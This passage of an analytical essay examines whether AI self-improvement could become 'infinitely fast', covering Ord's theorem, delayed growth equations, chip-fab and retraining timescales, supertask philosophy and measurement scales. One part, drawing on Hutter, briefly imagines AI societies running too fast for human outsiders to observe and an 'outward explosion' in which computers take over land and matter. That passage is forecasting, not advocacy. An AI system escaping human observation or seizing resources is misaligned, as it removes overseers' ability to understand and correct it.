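A round that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. The doubling time can therefore shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same, if each round multiplies capability by more than the last. With the yearly rounds in the table above, capability grows 382-fold between years seven and eight, a doubling time of about six weeks. A year later, the doubling time is three weeks. There cannot be a blow-up, because every round still takes a year, though someone who saw only the doubling times might expect one.

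This is why Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training, on very large amounts of data) and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Capability measurements alone don't contain this information.

Another way to represent the wait is a delayed equation, in which the rate of progress depends on the level some time *T* ago:

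dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

With a fixed delay *T*, this equation has no blow-up date either. Over any period of length *T*, the rate of progress depends only on capability levels reached before the period began. Those levels are finite, so capability is still finite at the end of the period, and the same reasoning applies to the next period.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, used a delayed equation to work out how much extra research could help. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further research gets harder, and calls the result the reproduction number, *R*. If *R* is above 1, a small gain in capability leads to a larger one after the delay. If it is below 1, the effect dies away. A small gain then grows at a rate λ that satisfies

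λ + s = sR·e^(−λT)

where *s* stands for how fast research is moving, weighted by how quickly it gets harder. The exponential is there because the gain that speeds up research today is the one from a time *T* ago, when it was smaller. Since λ is positive whenever *R* is above 1, R·e^(−λT) must be greater than 1, which means that λ is always less than (ln R)/T.

More research therefore cannot speed up progress beyond a certain limit. Suppose that *R* is 2, the delay is a year and *s* is 1 per year. A small gain then doubles in about 22 months. Making *s* ten times as large cuts this to about 13 months, but no further increase can bring it below 12. A six-month delay would lower that minimum to six months. Burtsev notes that, in practice, difficulties in coordinating research and splitting it into parallel tasks may slow the work before it reaches the limit. He uses his numerical scenarios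 to demonstrate the mechanism, not to make forecasts.

### What happens when rounds stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes could get arbitrarily close to zero. AI might shorten each kind of round by a large factor, but he expects each kind to have a minimum length. If so, and if each round still improves capability by a constant percentage, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases.

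Growth is at first ordinary exponential growth, driven by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off near some ceiling. The growth rate rises more slowly near the end of the super-exponential phase, so a curve fitted to the earlier part of that phase would overestimate later growth.

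Suppose the first round takes a year, and each round raises capability by 10% and takes 10% less time than the last. If rounds can keep getting shorter without limit, capability becomes infinite after ten years. The next table shows what happens if rounds stop getting shorter once they reach a week or three months.

| Shortest possible round | Rounds stop shortening after | Capability by then | Growth from then on |
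|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 9.8 years | 37 times the starting level | 144-fold a year |
| Three months | 7.7 years | 3.8 times the starting level | 46% a year |

Growth of 46% a year is only slightly faster than doubling every two years, the familiar pace at which Yudkowsky's series began, while growth of 144-fold a year has no precedent in the history of computing. The rate of progress stays finite in both cases, so the important question is how short a round can get.

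The assumption that each round brings the same percentage gain also matters. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth would eventually become linear. If each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth could remain super-exponential even with rounds of fixed length, as in the yearly column of the first table. Ord considers constant percentage gains quite plausible, but he has no data showing that they would continue.

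### How long the rounds take today

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can improve AI software, it can improve chip technology, and together with robots it can build more chip factories (fabs). The time each round takes differs enormously between the loops. The table uses the paper's estimates, with Ord's for the two extremes.

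| What AI improves | What has to happen before the improvement helps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The software around a model, such as its tools and instructions | Restart the agent with the new version | seconds |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | Adjust an existing model | much less than three months |
| The method for training a model from scratch | Train a new leading model | about three months |
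| Chip technology | Adapt the fabs and make a stock of new chips | many months |
| Chip production | Build new fabs | years |
| The method of printing circuits | Develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips | decades |

The fastest loop, in which an agent keeps rewriting its own tools and instructions, comes closest to the halving series but changes only a small part of the system. The agent may improve for a while, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. In terms of his theorem, the rounds may be short enough, but the gains may have a finite sum. Slower loops allow more improvement, but each round takes longer.

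A new chip design can go into production within weeks if it suits an existing fab. But one improved chip makes little difference when AI developers already have large numbers of older ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months, based on the annual doubling of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips. They add that developers could get enough chips for one large training run sooner by giving it a bigger share of the supply.

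Making each chip takes time as well. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, explains that the number of manufacturing steps rises sharply with each new process, so silicon wafers spend longer in the factory. Figures in weeks are harder to find, but Silicon Forward's *Chips from Sand to Silicon* gives up to 16 to 18 weeks for making the wafer and another 8 to 10 for packaging and testing. Its sourcing is thin, so these figures are only a rough guide.

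TSMC (2026), the world's largest contract chipmaker, said on an earnings call in April that building a fab takes two to three years and bringing it up to full output takes another one to two. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said there were "no shortcuts." He was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan to make chips himself, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But TSMC also had a reason to build quickly, because its customers wanted more chips than it could make. In January, in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei had said that the $52–56 billion the company planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He expected a larger increase in 2028 and 2029.

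Historical averages are similar. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) found that about 635 new fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, excluding time for permits and preparation. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the average rose from 665 to 918 days in the United States and from 610 to 642 in Taiwan. In China, it fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

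Computers became vastly faster over those three decades, yet fabs in the United States and Taiwan took longer to build at the end than at the beginning. This is some evidence that faster computers alone do not shorten construction. The comparison is imperfect because fabs also became more complex, and VerWey blames part of the American delay on slow permitting. It also does not show what AI could do if it managed the whole project and controlled capable robots.

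Differences between countries suggest that fabs now take well over the minimum time to build. Semiconductor Digest reported 38 months for a fab in the United States and 34 in Europe, counted from permitting and design to the first production of wafers, but only about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, from the construction company Exyte, gives a Taiwanese average of 19 months up to the handover of the building. TSMC needed about five years for its first fab in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. The article attributes this to labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers, and reports that TSMC expected to approach its usual two years once it had found reliable contractors.

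Knowledge and organisation can therefore shorten the wait considerably, and AI might supply both. But going from five years to two, or from 38 months to 19, roughly halves the wait once, and the halving series requires another such reduction in every round, without end.

### What AI has shortened so far

AI's best-known contribution to chip design is in layout, deciding where the large blocks of circuitry go on a chip. In 2021, a Google team reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning program could do this in under six hours, while human engineers needed months. Google said the results were at least as good as the engineers' and that it had used the method for its own AI chips.

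In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego disputed the comparison. They tested the version that Google had made public and found that older automatic methods usually did better. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the test had left out the program's training on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. The dispute matters more for the reputation of reinforcement learning than for generation time, since the older methods also finish within about a day. Either way, software can do this step quickly, but it is only one step in making a working chip.

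AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best. It made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%, or less than a day in a three-month run. DeepMind reported a larger saving in human effort, with days of automated experiments replacing weeks of expert work on such calculations. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip, but that improvement can't be used until the rest of the chip is designed and the chip is manufactured.

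The reported gains in manufacturing are small. Wei said in January 2026 that AI had raised productivity in TSMC's own fabs by 1% or 2%. This gives slightly more output from existing fabs, which is valuable when chips are scarce, but the figure doesn't measure how long a new fab takes to build.

He also said that a company needs two to three years of preparation before it can design a product for an advanced manufacturing process, and another one to two years to reach large-scale production once customers have approved the product. AI could plausibly help most with the preparation, since much of it is engineering work at a computer. But even if AI cut the preparation to nothing, the one to two years of ramping up would remain, so the two stages together would take a quarter to half as long as they do now. To shorten them further, AI would have to speed up the factory work too.

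Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip technology, and chip production last. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies have direct access to their own data and working methods. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that researchers pass on in person. They also expect people who want fast progress to start with the shortest loops and work on shortening the longer ones as the gains from the shorter ones run out. If they are right, today's fab times cannot rule out a rapid explosion in software, though they could greatly affect what happens after it.

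### Would retraining get in the way?

Training a leading model from scratch took about three months in 2025, which makes retraining the obvious obstacle to rapid improvement in software. Tom Davidson examined this problem for the research group Forethought in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

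Davidson's argument begins with AI systems that do all the research on AI software. His rough estimate is that the software's efficiency would have to double about five times before software research went twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, developers would also have to train each new model in half the time. They could do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half as much computing, instead of a more capable model with the same amount. The pace would then double after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration would take about 20% longer.

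Retraining makes a bigger difference if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two. The argument also assumes that developers can spread the training over enough chips to finish it sooner. If they can't, Davidson says, retraining could slow things down much more.

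He also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gives a larger delay. It begins when AI takes over all the research, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the computing power then goes into research and half into training. The table shows how many months pass before the model's efficiency becomes infinite. Davidson uses this point to mark the end of the explosion but does not expect efficiency to literally become infinite.

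| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first analysis. Most of the difference comes from how suddenly AI takes over. The first analysis assumes a gradual takeover, in which developers have already been shortening their training runs for some time. In the spreadsheet the takeover is abrupt, and the first run still takes 30 or 100 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs are much shorter by then or developers can get large gains without training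 from scratch. He left out post-training and more efficient ways of running existing models, which might provide such gains.

The spreadsheet is a weaker test than the note's title suggests because it trains one model continuously, so each improvement in the training method helps immediately and training never has to restart. Forethought mentions a version by another researcher, Ege Erdil, that does require new models to start from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

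The first analysis has separate rounds, but it still has a blow-up date only because it lets training runs keep halving forever. If a run needs some minimum time, Ord's theorem rules out the blow-up. Even then, retraining might not keep progress slow, because the minimum could take effect very late. If run time halves with every six doublings of efficiency, a 90-day run shrinks to about 17 hours after 42 doublings. By then, software would be more than four trillion times as efficient as when AI took over the research.

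## What an infinite rate could mean

If rounds of improvement kept getting shorter without limit, calling progress "infinitely fast" could mean three different things: that infinitely many improvements had happened, that the rate of progress had passed every bound, or that capability had passed every bound. Infinitely many improvements can happen while progress stays slow, and the rate can pass every bound even if capability hardly rises.

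### Three infinities

Suppose that one improvement adds half a unit of capability in half a year, the next adds a quarter of a unit in a quarter of a year, and the *n*th adds 1/2ⁿ units in 1/2ⁿ years. After one year, infinitely many improvements have arrived. The average rate in every round was one unit a year, so together they have added one unit, the same as steady progress at that rate. If the *n*th improvement added only 1/3ⁿ units and still took 1/2ⁿ years, progress would slow to 0.017 units a year by the tenth round, yet there would still be infinitely many improvements within the year.

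In the formula A = −√(T − t), the rate of progress becomes infinite at time *T*, but the level of capability stays finite. Adding 10 to keep capability positive and setting *T* to year four gives A = 10 − √(4 − t). Capability starts at 8 and reaches 10 in year four, a rise of 25%. One second before the end, the rate is about 2,800 units a year, but so little time remains that capability rises by less than 0.0002. The radius of an evaporating droplet roughly follows the same curve upside down. Its surface area shrinks at a fairly steady pace, so its radius shrinks faster and faster, and the formula gives an infinite speed at the moment the droplet vanishes.

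Capability *A* itself grows without limit as time *t* approaches a date *T* only if it follows a formula like *A* = 1/(*T* − *t*). With time in years, *A* reaches 1,000 about nine hours before *T* and a million about half a minute before.

The table shows versions of all three with separate rounds.

| What grows without limit | Gain in round *n* | Length of round *n* in years | Total gain | Total time | Average rate in round *n*, per year |
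|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of improvements | 1/2ⁿ | 1/2ⁿ | 1 | 1 year | 1 |
| The number and the rate | 1/2ⁿ | 1/4ⁿ | 1 | 4 months | 2ⁿ |
| The number, the rate and the level | 1 | 1/2ⁿ | no limit | 1 year | 2ⁿ |

The table uses average rates because, in a model with separate rounds, capability jumps at the end of each round. The instantaneous rate is infinite in a trivial sense at each jump and zero the rest of the time.

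If capability grows without limit before a fixed date, the rate must also grow without limit, because a limited rate over a limited time gives a limited gain. If every round takes some time and brings a finite gain, the rate can grow without limit only if there are infinitely many rounds. But infinitely many rounds do not guarantee an unlimited rate, and an unlimited rate does not guarantee unlimited capability, which is why Ord's theorem has a separate condition on the gains.

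Published definitions differ on whether the quantity itself must become infinite. Sandberg defines infinite progress as a rate that goes to infinity in finite time, which would include a rise from 8 to 10 if the rate became infinite along the way. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, defines a singularity as an infinite change in an observable quantity in finite time, which would exclude that rise.

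### No one gets to the infinite part

The formula 1/(T − t) has no value at t = T, because it would require dividing by zero. "The rate becomes infinite" means that for any number, however large, there is a moment before T after which the rate stays above that number until T. The rate is finite at every moment before T. The square-root curve has a level of 10 at year four, but it has no rate there.

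So no machine in any of these models works at an infinite rate. There is no last machine before *T*, because every machine in the series has a successor.

Philosophers have studied this situation for decades. They call it a *supertask*, an infinite sequence of separate actions completed in a finite time. Thomson (1954) introduced the word in *Tasks and Super-Tasks* and discussed an idea of Bertrand Russell's from the 1930s that closely resembles Yudkowsky's series. Russell imagined a man who gains skill so quickly that he performs each operation in half the time of the one before. The infinite sequence would take twice as long as the first operation, and Russell concluded that completing it was merely "medically impossible".

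Thomson thought that this explained nothing. He wrote, "An infinity of possible machines is not the possibility of an infinity-machine." He granted that for any number *n* we can imagine a man who performs *n* tasks in two minutes and then improves enough to perform *n* + 1. But it does not follow that we can imagine a man who has made all of these improvements. Similarly, if we could cut a bar of chocolate into any finite number of pieces, it would not follow that we could cut it into infinitely many.

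This is a good objection to the argument that the whole infinite series could exist because each computer could design a better one. Yudkowsky avoids this mistake, but only by assuming a date for every doubling. If every computer in the series arrives on its date, all of them arrive before year four. The assumption that the schedule holds for every *n* is doubtful.

### Thomson's lamp

Thomson also tried to show that completing a supertask is logically impossible. He imagined a lamp with a button that switches it on if it is off and off if it is on. Someone presses the button after one minute, again after another half-minute, again after another quarter-minute, and so on. Is the lamp on or off after two minutes? Thomson argued that it must be one or the other, but that it cannot be on, because the person never turned it on without turning it off again, and it cannot be off, because after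 first turning it on, the person never turned it off without turning it on again.

Benacerraf (1962), in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*, showed that the argument fails because both halves are only about moments before the two minutes are up. The instructions determine the lamp's state at each of those moments, but not at two minutes. If Aladdin and Bernard both follow the instructions perfectly, Aladdin's lamp could be on afterwards and Bernard's off without contradicting anything in the story. Likewise, a rule that calls 1/2 foul, 1/4 fair, 1/8 foul and so on does not determine whether zero is fair or foul.

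The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) describes an example by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton in which a metal ball bounces infinitely many times in two minutes. The ball spends one minute in the air, then half a minute, then a quarter, and so on. Whenever it touches the metal plate below, it completes a circuit and lights a lamp. After two minutes, the ball lies still on the plate and the lamp is on. If contact breaks the circuit instead, the lamp ends up off.

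Part of the disagreement comes from the word "complete", which can mean performing a task's last step or performing every step. The two meanings are equivalent for finite tasks, but a supertask may have no last step, so it could be completed only in the second sense.

Benacerraf claimed only that Thomson had not proved supertasks impossible, and he suspected that nobody would find an easy proof either way. He also said he could not describe any circumstances that would justify saying someone had completed a supertask, partly because below some length we cannot tell an interval from a shorter one. If he is right, no observation could confirm that infinitely many redesigns had taken place.

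Later work on the logic has mostly kept this conclusion. Copeland's *Accelerating Turing Machines* argues that a computer that speeds up in this way is not logically impossible. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a course text, notes that when a supertask leads to a contradiction, the contradiction always seems traceable to some added assumption. We therefore cannot dismiss the halving series as self-contradictory.

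Infinitely many steps could not fit into a finite time if every step had to take some minimum time. Benacerraf noted that a contradiction would follow if such a minimum were part of the meaning of "task". *Supertasks Accelerating Turing Machines and Uncomputability* points out that Alan Turing's 1936 description of computing machines does not specify how long a step takes, and that later writers assume a minimum without saying so. Redesigning a computer very plausibly does take some minimum time, but because of engineering and physics, not the meaning of "task".

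### Smaller machines that build still smaller ones

In *Building Infinite Machines* (2001), the mathematician E. B. Davies described how a supertask could work mechanically. He imagined a universe with Newton's laws and continuous space and matter, where there is no limit to how small a part can be. Each machine builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, and the infinite series finishes in a finite time.

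If a machine is copied at half its size and the parts move at the same speeds, each movement covers half the distance, so the copy works twice as fast. Its parts have to accelerate twice as hard, but they have an eighth of the mass, so the forces on them are a quarter as large. These forces act on a quarter of the area, so the stress on the material is unchanged. If every copy is half the size of the one before, all the copies together weigh a seventh as much as the original. Nothing in the series has to move infinitely fast, weigh an infinite amount or withstand an infinite force.

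Real matter is made of atoms, and a machine ten centimetres across would be about as wide as an atom after thirty halvings. Davies's construction therefore shows only what Newton's laws would allow in a continuous world. Steinhart (2007), in *Infinitely Complex Machines*, argues that infinite machines are worth studying as upper bounds on finite ones, whether or not any exist.

*Inverted Thompson's lamp paradox* (2018) changes the order of the lamp's operations and finds that a machine of Davies's kind then behaves unpredictably, which casts doubt on whether such a machine is possible even in the continuous world. Unpredictability is a weaker objection than a contradiction, because the laws and instructions may leave the outcome open, as with Thomson's lamp.

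The construction also leaves out most of what people mean by technological progress. Davies's later machines are copies, so once the copying method works, nobody has to discover anything new. The argument about self-improving computers requires a new improvement in the design each round, and the ability to make infinitely many copies does not show that infinitely many improvements are possible.

### What would exist afterwards?

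Even if Yudkowsky's series somehow ran all the way through, it would not follow that an infinitely fast computer would exist in year four. Every computer in the series has a finite speed, and completing the series does not add another computer to it. Thomson made the same point about a machine that adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, printing each subtotal. The subtotals get as close to 2 as we like, but the machine never prints a 2.

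Year four may not contain anything infinite, even if growth before it has no limit. The *Supertasks* article illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematicians John Littlewood and Sheldon Ross. Someone puts balls 1 to 10 into a jar and takes out ball 1, then puts in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and so on, faster and faster. The jar contains 9 balls, then 18, then 27, and the number grows without limit. Yet if balls move continuously, so that none can suddenly jump back into the jar, the jar is empty at the end, because every ball *n* left at step *n*.

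The same could happen with computers. If each computer leaves its predecessors running, there are infinitely many computers at the start of year four, each with a finite speed. If each one instead dismantles its predecessor for materials, there are none left, because every computer has been dismantled by its successor. The speed of the newest computer follows the same curve in both cases.

Davies's shrinking copies resemble another of Benacerraf's examples, a genie who runs towards a finishing line and shrinks in proportion to the distance left. He passes every point before the line but never stands on it, because his size there would be zero.

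Some results would still be available after *T*, however. Suppose the machines search the decimal expansion of π for a run of a thousand consecutive 7s, and raise a flag outside the machinery if they find one. The flag moves at most once, so if nothing disturbs it at the last instant, we could look at it afterwards and know whether such a run exists. An ordinary computer would search forever if there were no such run. Copeland uses questions of this kind to show what accelerating machines could do. Anything that settles down before *T*, as the flag and the bouncing ball do, has a natural state afterwards. The speed of the newest computer never settles, so the series alone doesn't determine what happens to it.

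### Readings that need no infinite state

Most talk of infinite progress is easier to defend if it makes no claim about *T* itself. The most literal version is that **capability passes every finite level before a fixed date**. This is coherent, and it is what singular growth means. It is also very demanding, because it requires that capability have no ceiling, however high, and that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Nobody could ever verify it, because at any moment before the date, capability has passed only finitely many of the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes it.

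An infinite rate could also mean that **people or machines complete all reachable technology**. This is coherent if the list of possible inventions is finite, but it then contradicts the claim that technology passes every level. Sandberg considers a universe with a finite number of useful facts, which get harder to find as fewer remain. Knowledge then follows a logistic curve, which never reaches its ceiling, so "completed" has to mean something like 99% known. Going from 1% to 99% would take about 35 years if knowledge initially grew at 30% a year, and less than two years if it initially grew 144-fold a year, as in the earlier example with weekly rounds. The transition could therefore be very abrupt without anything becoming infinite.

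This view also implies that technological progress then stops, though Sandberg notes that other kinds of value might continue to grow. If the list of possible inventions is infinite, finishing it by a fixed date is again a supertask.

### Too fast for whom?

Progress could also be **too fast for a particular observer to follow**. This idea is coherent and requires only a finite speed, but it means little until we know who the observer is. Someone who needs a month to understand each new computer in Yudkowsky's series falls behind at the sixth doubling, when the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start and six and a half weeks remain. Someone who needs only a day keeps up until the computers are 1,024 times as fast, about six weeks later.

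Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs running on ever faster computers, watched from outside by people whose brains stay as they are. For a while, the people can record what happens and study it in slow motion. But the recordings soon pile up. Each of Yudkowsky's doublings contains two years of work, so watching ten of them at human speed would take twenty years. Eventually the recording equipment can't keep up either, and the outsiders can measure only coarse properties such as heat. Hutter compares this to watching a black hole from a safe distance. He doubts that the outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence, and argues that compressed information would look like random noise to them anyway.

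That last argument applies better to the programs' internal messages than to their effects on the world. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter computes more and more efficiently, from an outward one, in which the computers take over more and more matter. In an outward explosion, outsiders would notice that they were losing their land even if they didn't understand the programs.

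Progress can surprise people without accelerating. Sandberg formalises a suggestion of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, but people are bad at noticing differences between machines far below the human level. The machines all look equally stupid for a long time, and then they suddenly seem to overtake us. An observer's impression that progress has sped up is therefore weak evidence that it has.

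### Progress by the machines' own clock

Hutter points out that if the programs and their virtual surroundings all speed up together, the inhabitants notice no change. If they can observe the outside world, they see it slow down and eventually almost stop.

A speed-up is therefore real and measurable as the ratio between two clocks, though not from either clock alone. But progress per unit of the machines' own time can be quite ordinary. In Yudkowsky's series, it stays at one doubling every two years, so by this measure the series is plain exponential growth.

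The feedback exponent from the earlier equations makes this more general. Suppose that capability, *A*, is the machines' speed, so that their clock runs *A* times as fast as ours. If dA/dt = kA^p by our clock, we divide by *A* to get the rate by theirs, which is kA^(p−1). The threshold for a blow-up therefore moves from an exponent of 1 to an exponent of 2:

| Feedback exponent *p* by our clock | Growth by our clock | Growth by the machines' clock |
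|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponential | linear |
| 1.5 | infinite by a fixed date | quadratic |
| 2 | infinite by a fixed date | exponential |
| 3 | infinite by a fixed date | infinite by a fixed date |

Hutter says that a hyperbolic speed-up would give the programs an endless subjective future. This is true only for exponents above 1 and up to 2. If the speed is 1/√(1 − t), for example, the exponent is 3, and the programs experience only two years before the blow-up at the end of our first year. Their subjective future can be finite like this only if each doubling takes less work than the one before, not just less calendar time. Yudkowsky's series assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work.

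An endless future would not guarantee endless progress. A closed, deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat itself. Hutter also notes that if extra computing power is used to add inhabitants instead of speeding them up, the society might produce more inventions per outside year, but no individual would think any faster. If the programs speed up while their surroundings do not, they have more time to think about each observation but receive less information per hour of their own time. A claim about subjective progress must therefore specify whose time it uses and what else speeds up.

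### A sign that the model has failed

Many researchers treat an infinity as **a sign that the model stops working before the date**, as Solomonoff did with his own equations. Such a model can still be useful, as the bouncing ball shows. The ideal ball bounces infinitely often in two minutes. A real one bounces more and more often, then stops leaving the plate once its bounces become small enough for the squashing of the ball to matter. If the idealised description fails after ten flights, it gets the number of bounces infinitely wrong, but it gets the time at which the bouncing ends right to within about an eighth of a second, which is how long the remaining flights would have taken.

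Some growth economists draw a harsher conclusion. Sandberg quotes a paper that rejects any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date or was zero at some finite date in the past. These conditions rule out feedback exponents above 1 and below 1 respectively, so only exactly exponential growth remains. This is too strict, because it rejects nearly every equation for what happens at dates for which nobody has data.

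People who read the infinity as a sign that the model fails need only believe that the model describes growth well up to some point, and that something it leaves out takes over before *T*. This reading doesn't require the result to be a vastly superhuman machine. It would also be correct if growth ended because the chip factories ran out of electricity.

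## Which quantity is supposed to grow without bound

The claim that progress will become infinitely fast is incomplete unless it is clear what is progressing. Yudkowsky took capability, *A*, to be computer speed, Solomonoff took it to be the size of the research community, and Davidson took it to be the efficiency of AI software. One of these could grow without limit while another levelled off, and an infinite value would be much less dramatic than it sounds for some quantities.

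### Six candidates

| Quantity | Unit | Does the unit have a ceiling? | What an infinite value would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | a count | no | whether there are programs worth running |
| Research efficiency | work done per unit of computing | no | whether it covers every kind of research |
| Economic output | money at constant prices | no | what people are buying |
| Benchmark score | usually the percentage of tasks solved | yes, 100% | (cannot occur) |
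| Intelligence | none agreed | depends on the definition | depends on the definition |
| "Technology" | none agreed | depends on the definition | depends on the definition |

Operations per second are easy to count but are a poor measure of what computers can do. In the discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, the AI researcher Alexander Chislenko imagined that we could already model a small insect's intelligence, and that forty years later computers had a million times the memory and speed. Without better design methods, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects".

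Researchers often combine hardware and software into a single measure called *effective compute*. A program that needs half as much computing for the same result counts as a doubling of the hardware. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, with factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms. They leave open how this growth translates into capability. Progress is exponential if capability is proportional to effective compute, but only linear if each new capability needs several times as much effective compute as the last.

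Ord points out that a model in which efficiency grows without limit describes an "efficiency explosion", not an intelligence explosion. Even unlimited effective compute might leave AI weak at some kinds of work. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and he thinks performance may level off on tasks that can't be checked this way.

Revenue has a clear unit, but extrapolating its growth can mislead too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does a simple extrapolation of the revenue of leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is most of today's world economy, so revenue could not keep quadrupling each year for long afterwards unless the whole economy did the same.

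Intelligence is the hardest of the six to measure. Many researchers test how many kinds of task a system can do, while François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Ord adds a second problem, which he thinks few people recognise. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not show how much more intelligent one system is than another. Many sets of numbers fit the same ranking, and they can give growth curves of different shapes.

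### The same progress on different scales

Chess players have Elo ratings, and each 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 400 points every five years. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| Year | Elo advantage | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
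| 5 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 15 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In chess, the rating grows linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the percentage of games won approaches a limit. Ord notes that some papers contrast chess with other fields because its progress has been only linear, when they could equally well have called it exponential. He finds it unclear which description is better.

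An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, and double-exponential growth into exponential growth. A claim that progress is faster than exponential can therefore be true on one scale and false on another.

A blow-up is harder to remove. If *A* passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, because every number is the logarithm of some finite level. Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. Similar measures have the same blow-up date. In Moravec's equations, his measure of knowledge is the logarithm of computer speed, so both become infinite at the same moment, although almost all the growth in knowledge comes at the very end.

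### Infinities that come from the units

Some measures become infinite when something ordinary happens. Suppose a machine breaks down 12 times in every thousand hours of use, and each month its engineers eliminate one of those breakdowns.

| Month | Breakdowns per 1,000 hours | Mean time between failures | Chance of finishing a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 83 hours | 98.8% |
| 6 | 6 | 167 hours | 99.4% |
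| 11 | 1 | 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| 12 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The *mean time between failures*, a standard engineering measure, here follows a perfect hyperbola that goes to infinity in month 12. The machine itself only goes from failing rarely to not failing at all. Mean time between failures and failure rate are not similar in Ord's sense, because the unlimited range of the first corresponds to a limited range of the second.

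Ord uses the same two measures to introduce a distinction from physics between a *coordinate singularity*, an infinity that results from how we measure something, and an *essential singularity*, which no change of coordinates can remove. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, unlike the one at the centre, resulted only from the choice of coordinates.

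The distinction is harder to apply to AI, because we can hide any blow-up by choosing a suitable scale. In Yudkowsky's series, the speed of computers becomes infinite in year four, but the time per calculation falls to zero. Physicists can look for quantities that are the same in all coordinates, but there is no agreed equivalent for intelligence. A practical test is whether the state that the bounded measure describes is possible. A machine that never breaks down is at least conceivable, but a computer that takes no time to calculate is just as implausible as one that is infinitely fast.

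Ord thinks measures that can harmlessly become infinite tend to be narrow. He also doubts that mean time between failures could drive an intelligence explosion, because it measures how long a system keeps working rather than how fast it works. Perfect reliability alone would not shorten each round of improvement towards zero.

### What an infinite time horizon would show

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure that could in principle become infinite. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people four hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

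Ord compares the time horizon to a mean time between failures. If a model made fatal mistakes at random, at a constant average rate per hour of human work, its horizon would be 69% of its mean time between failures. As the rate of mistakes fell to zero, the horizon would become infinite, and the model could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, however long they were. It might still lack creativity or be unable to learn continually or from a few examples. Other systems might also solve much harder problems with much less computing.

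Under this definition, a model can have an infinite horizon without being perfect. A model that solved 60% of tasks at every length would have one, because the horizon is finite only if success drops below half as tasks get longer.

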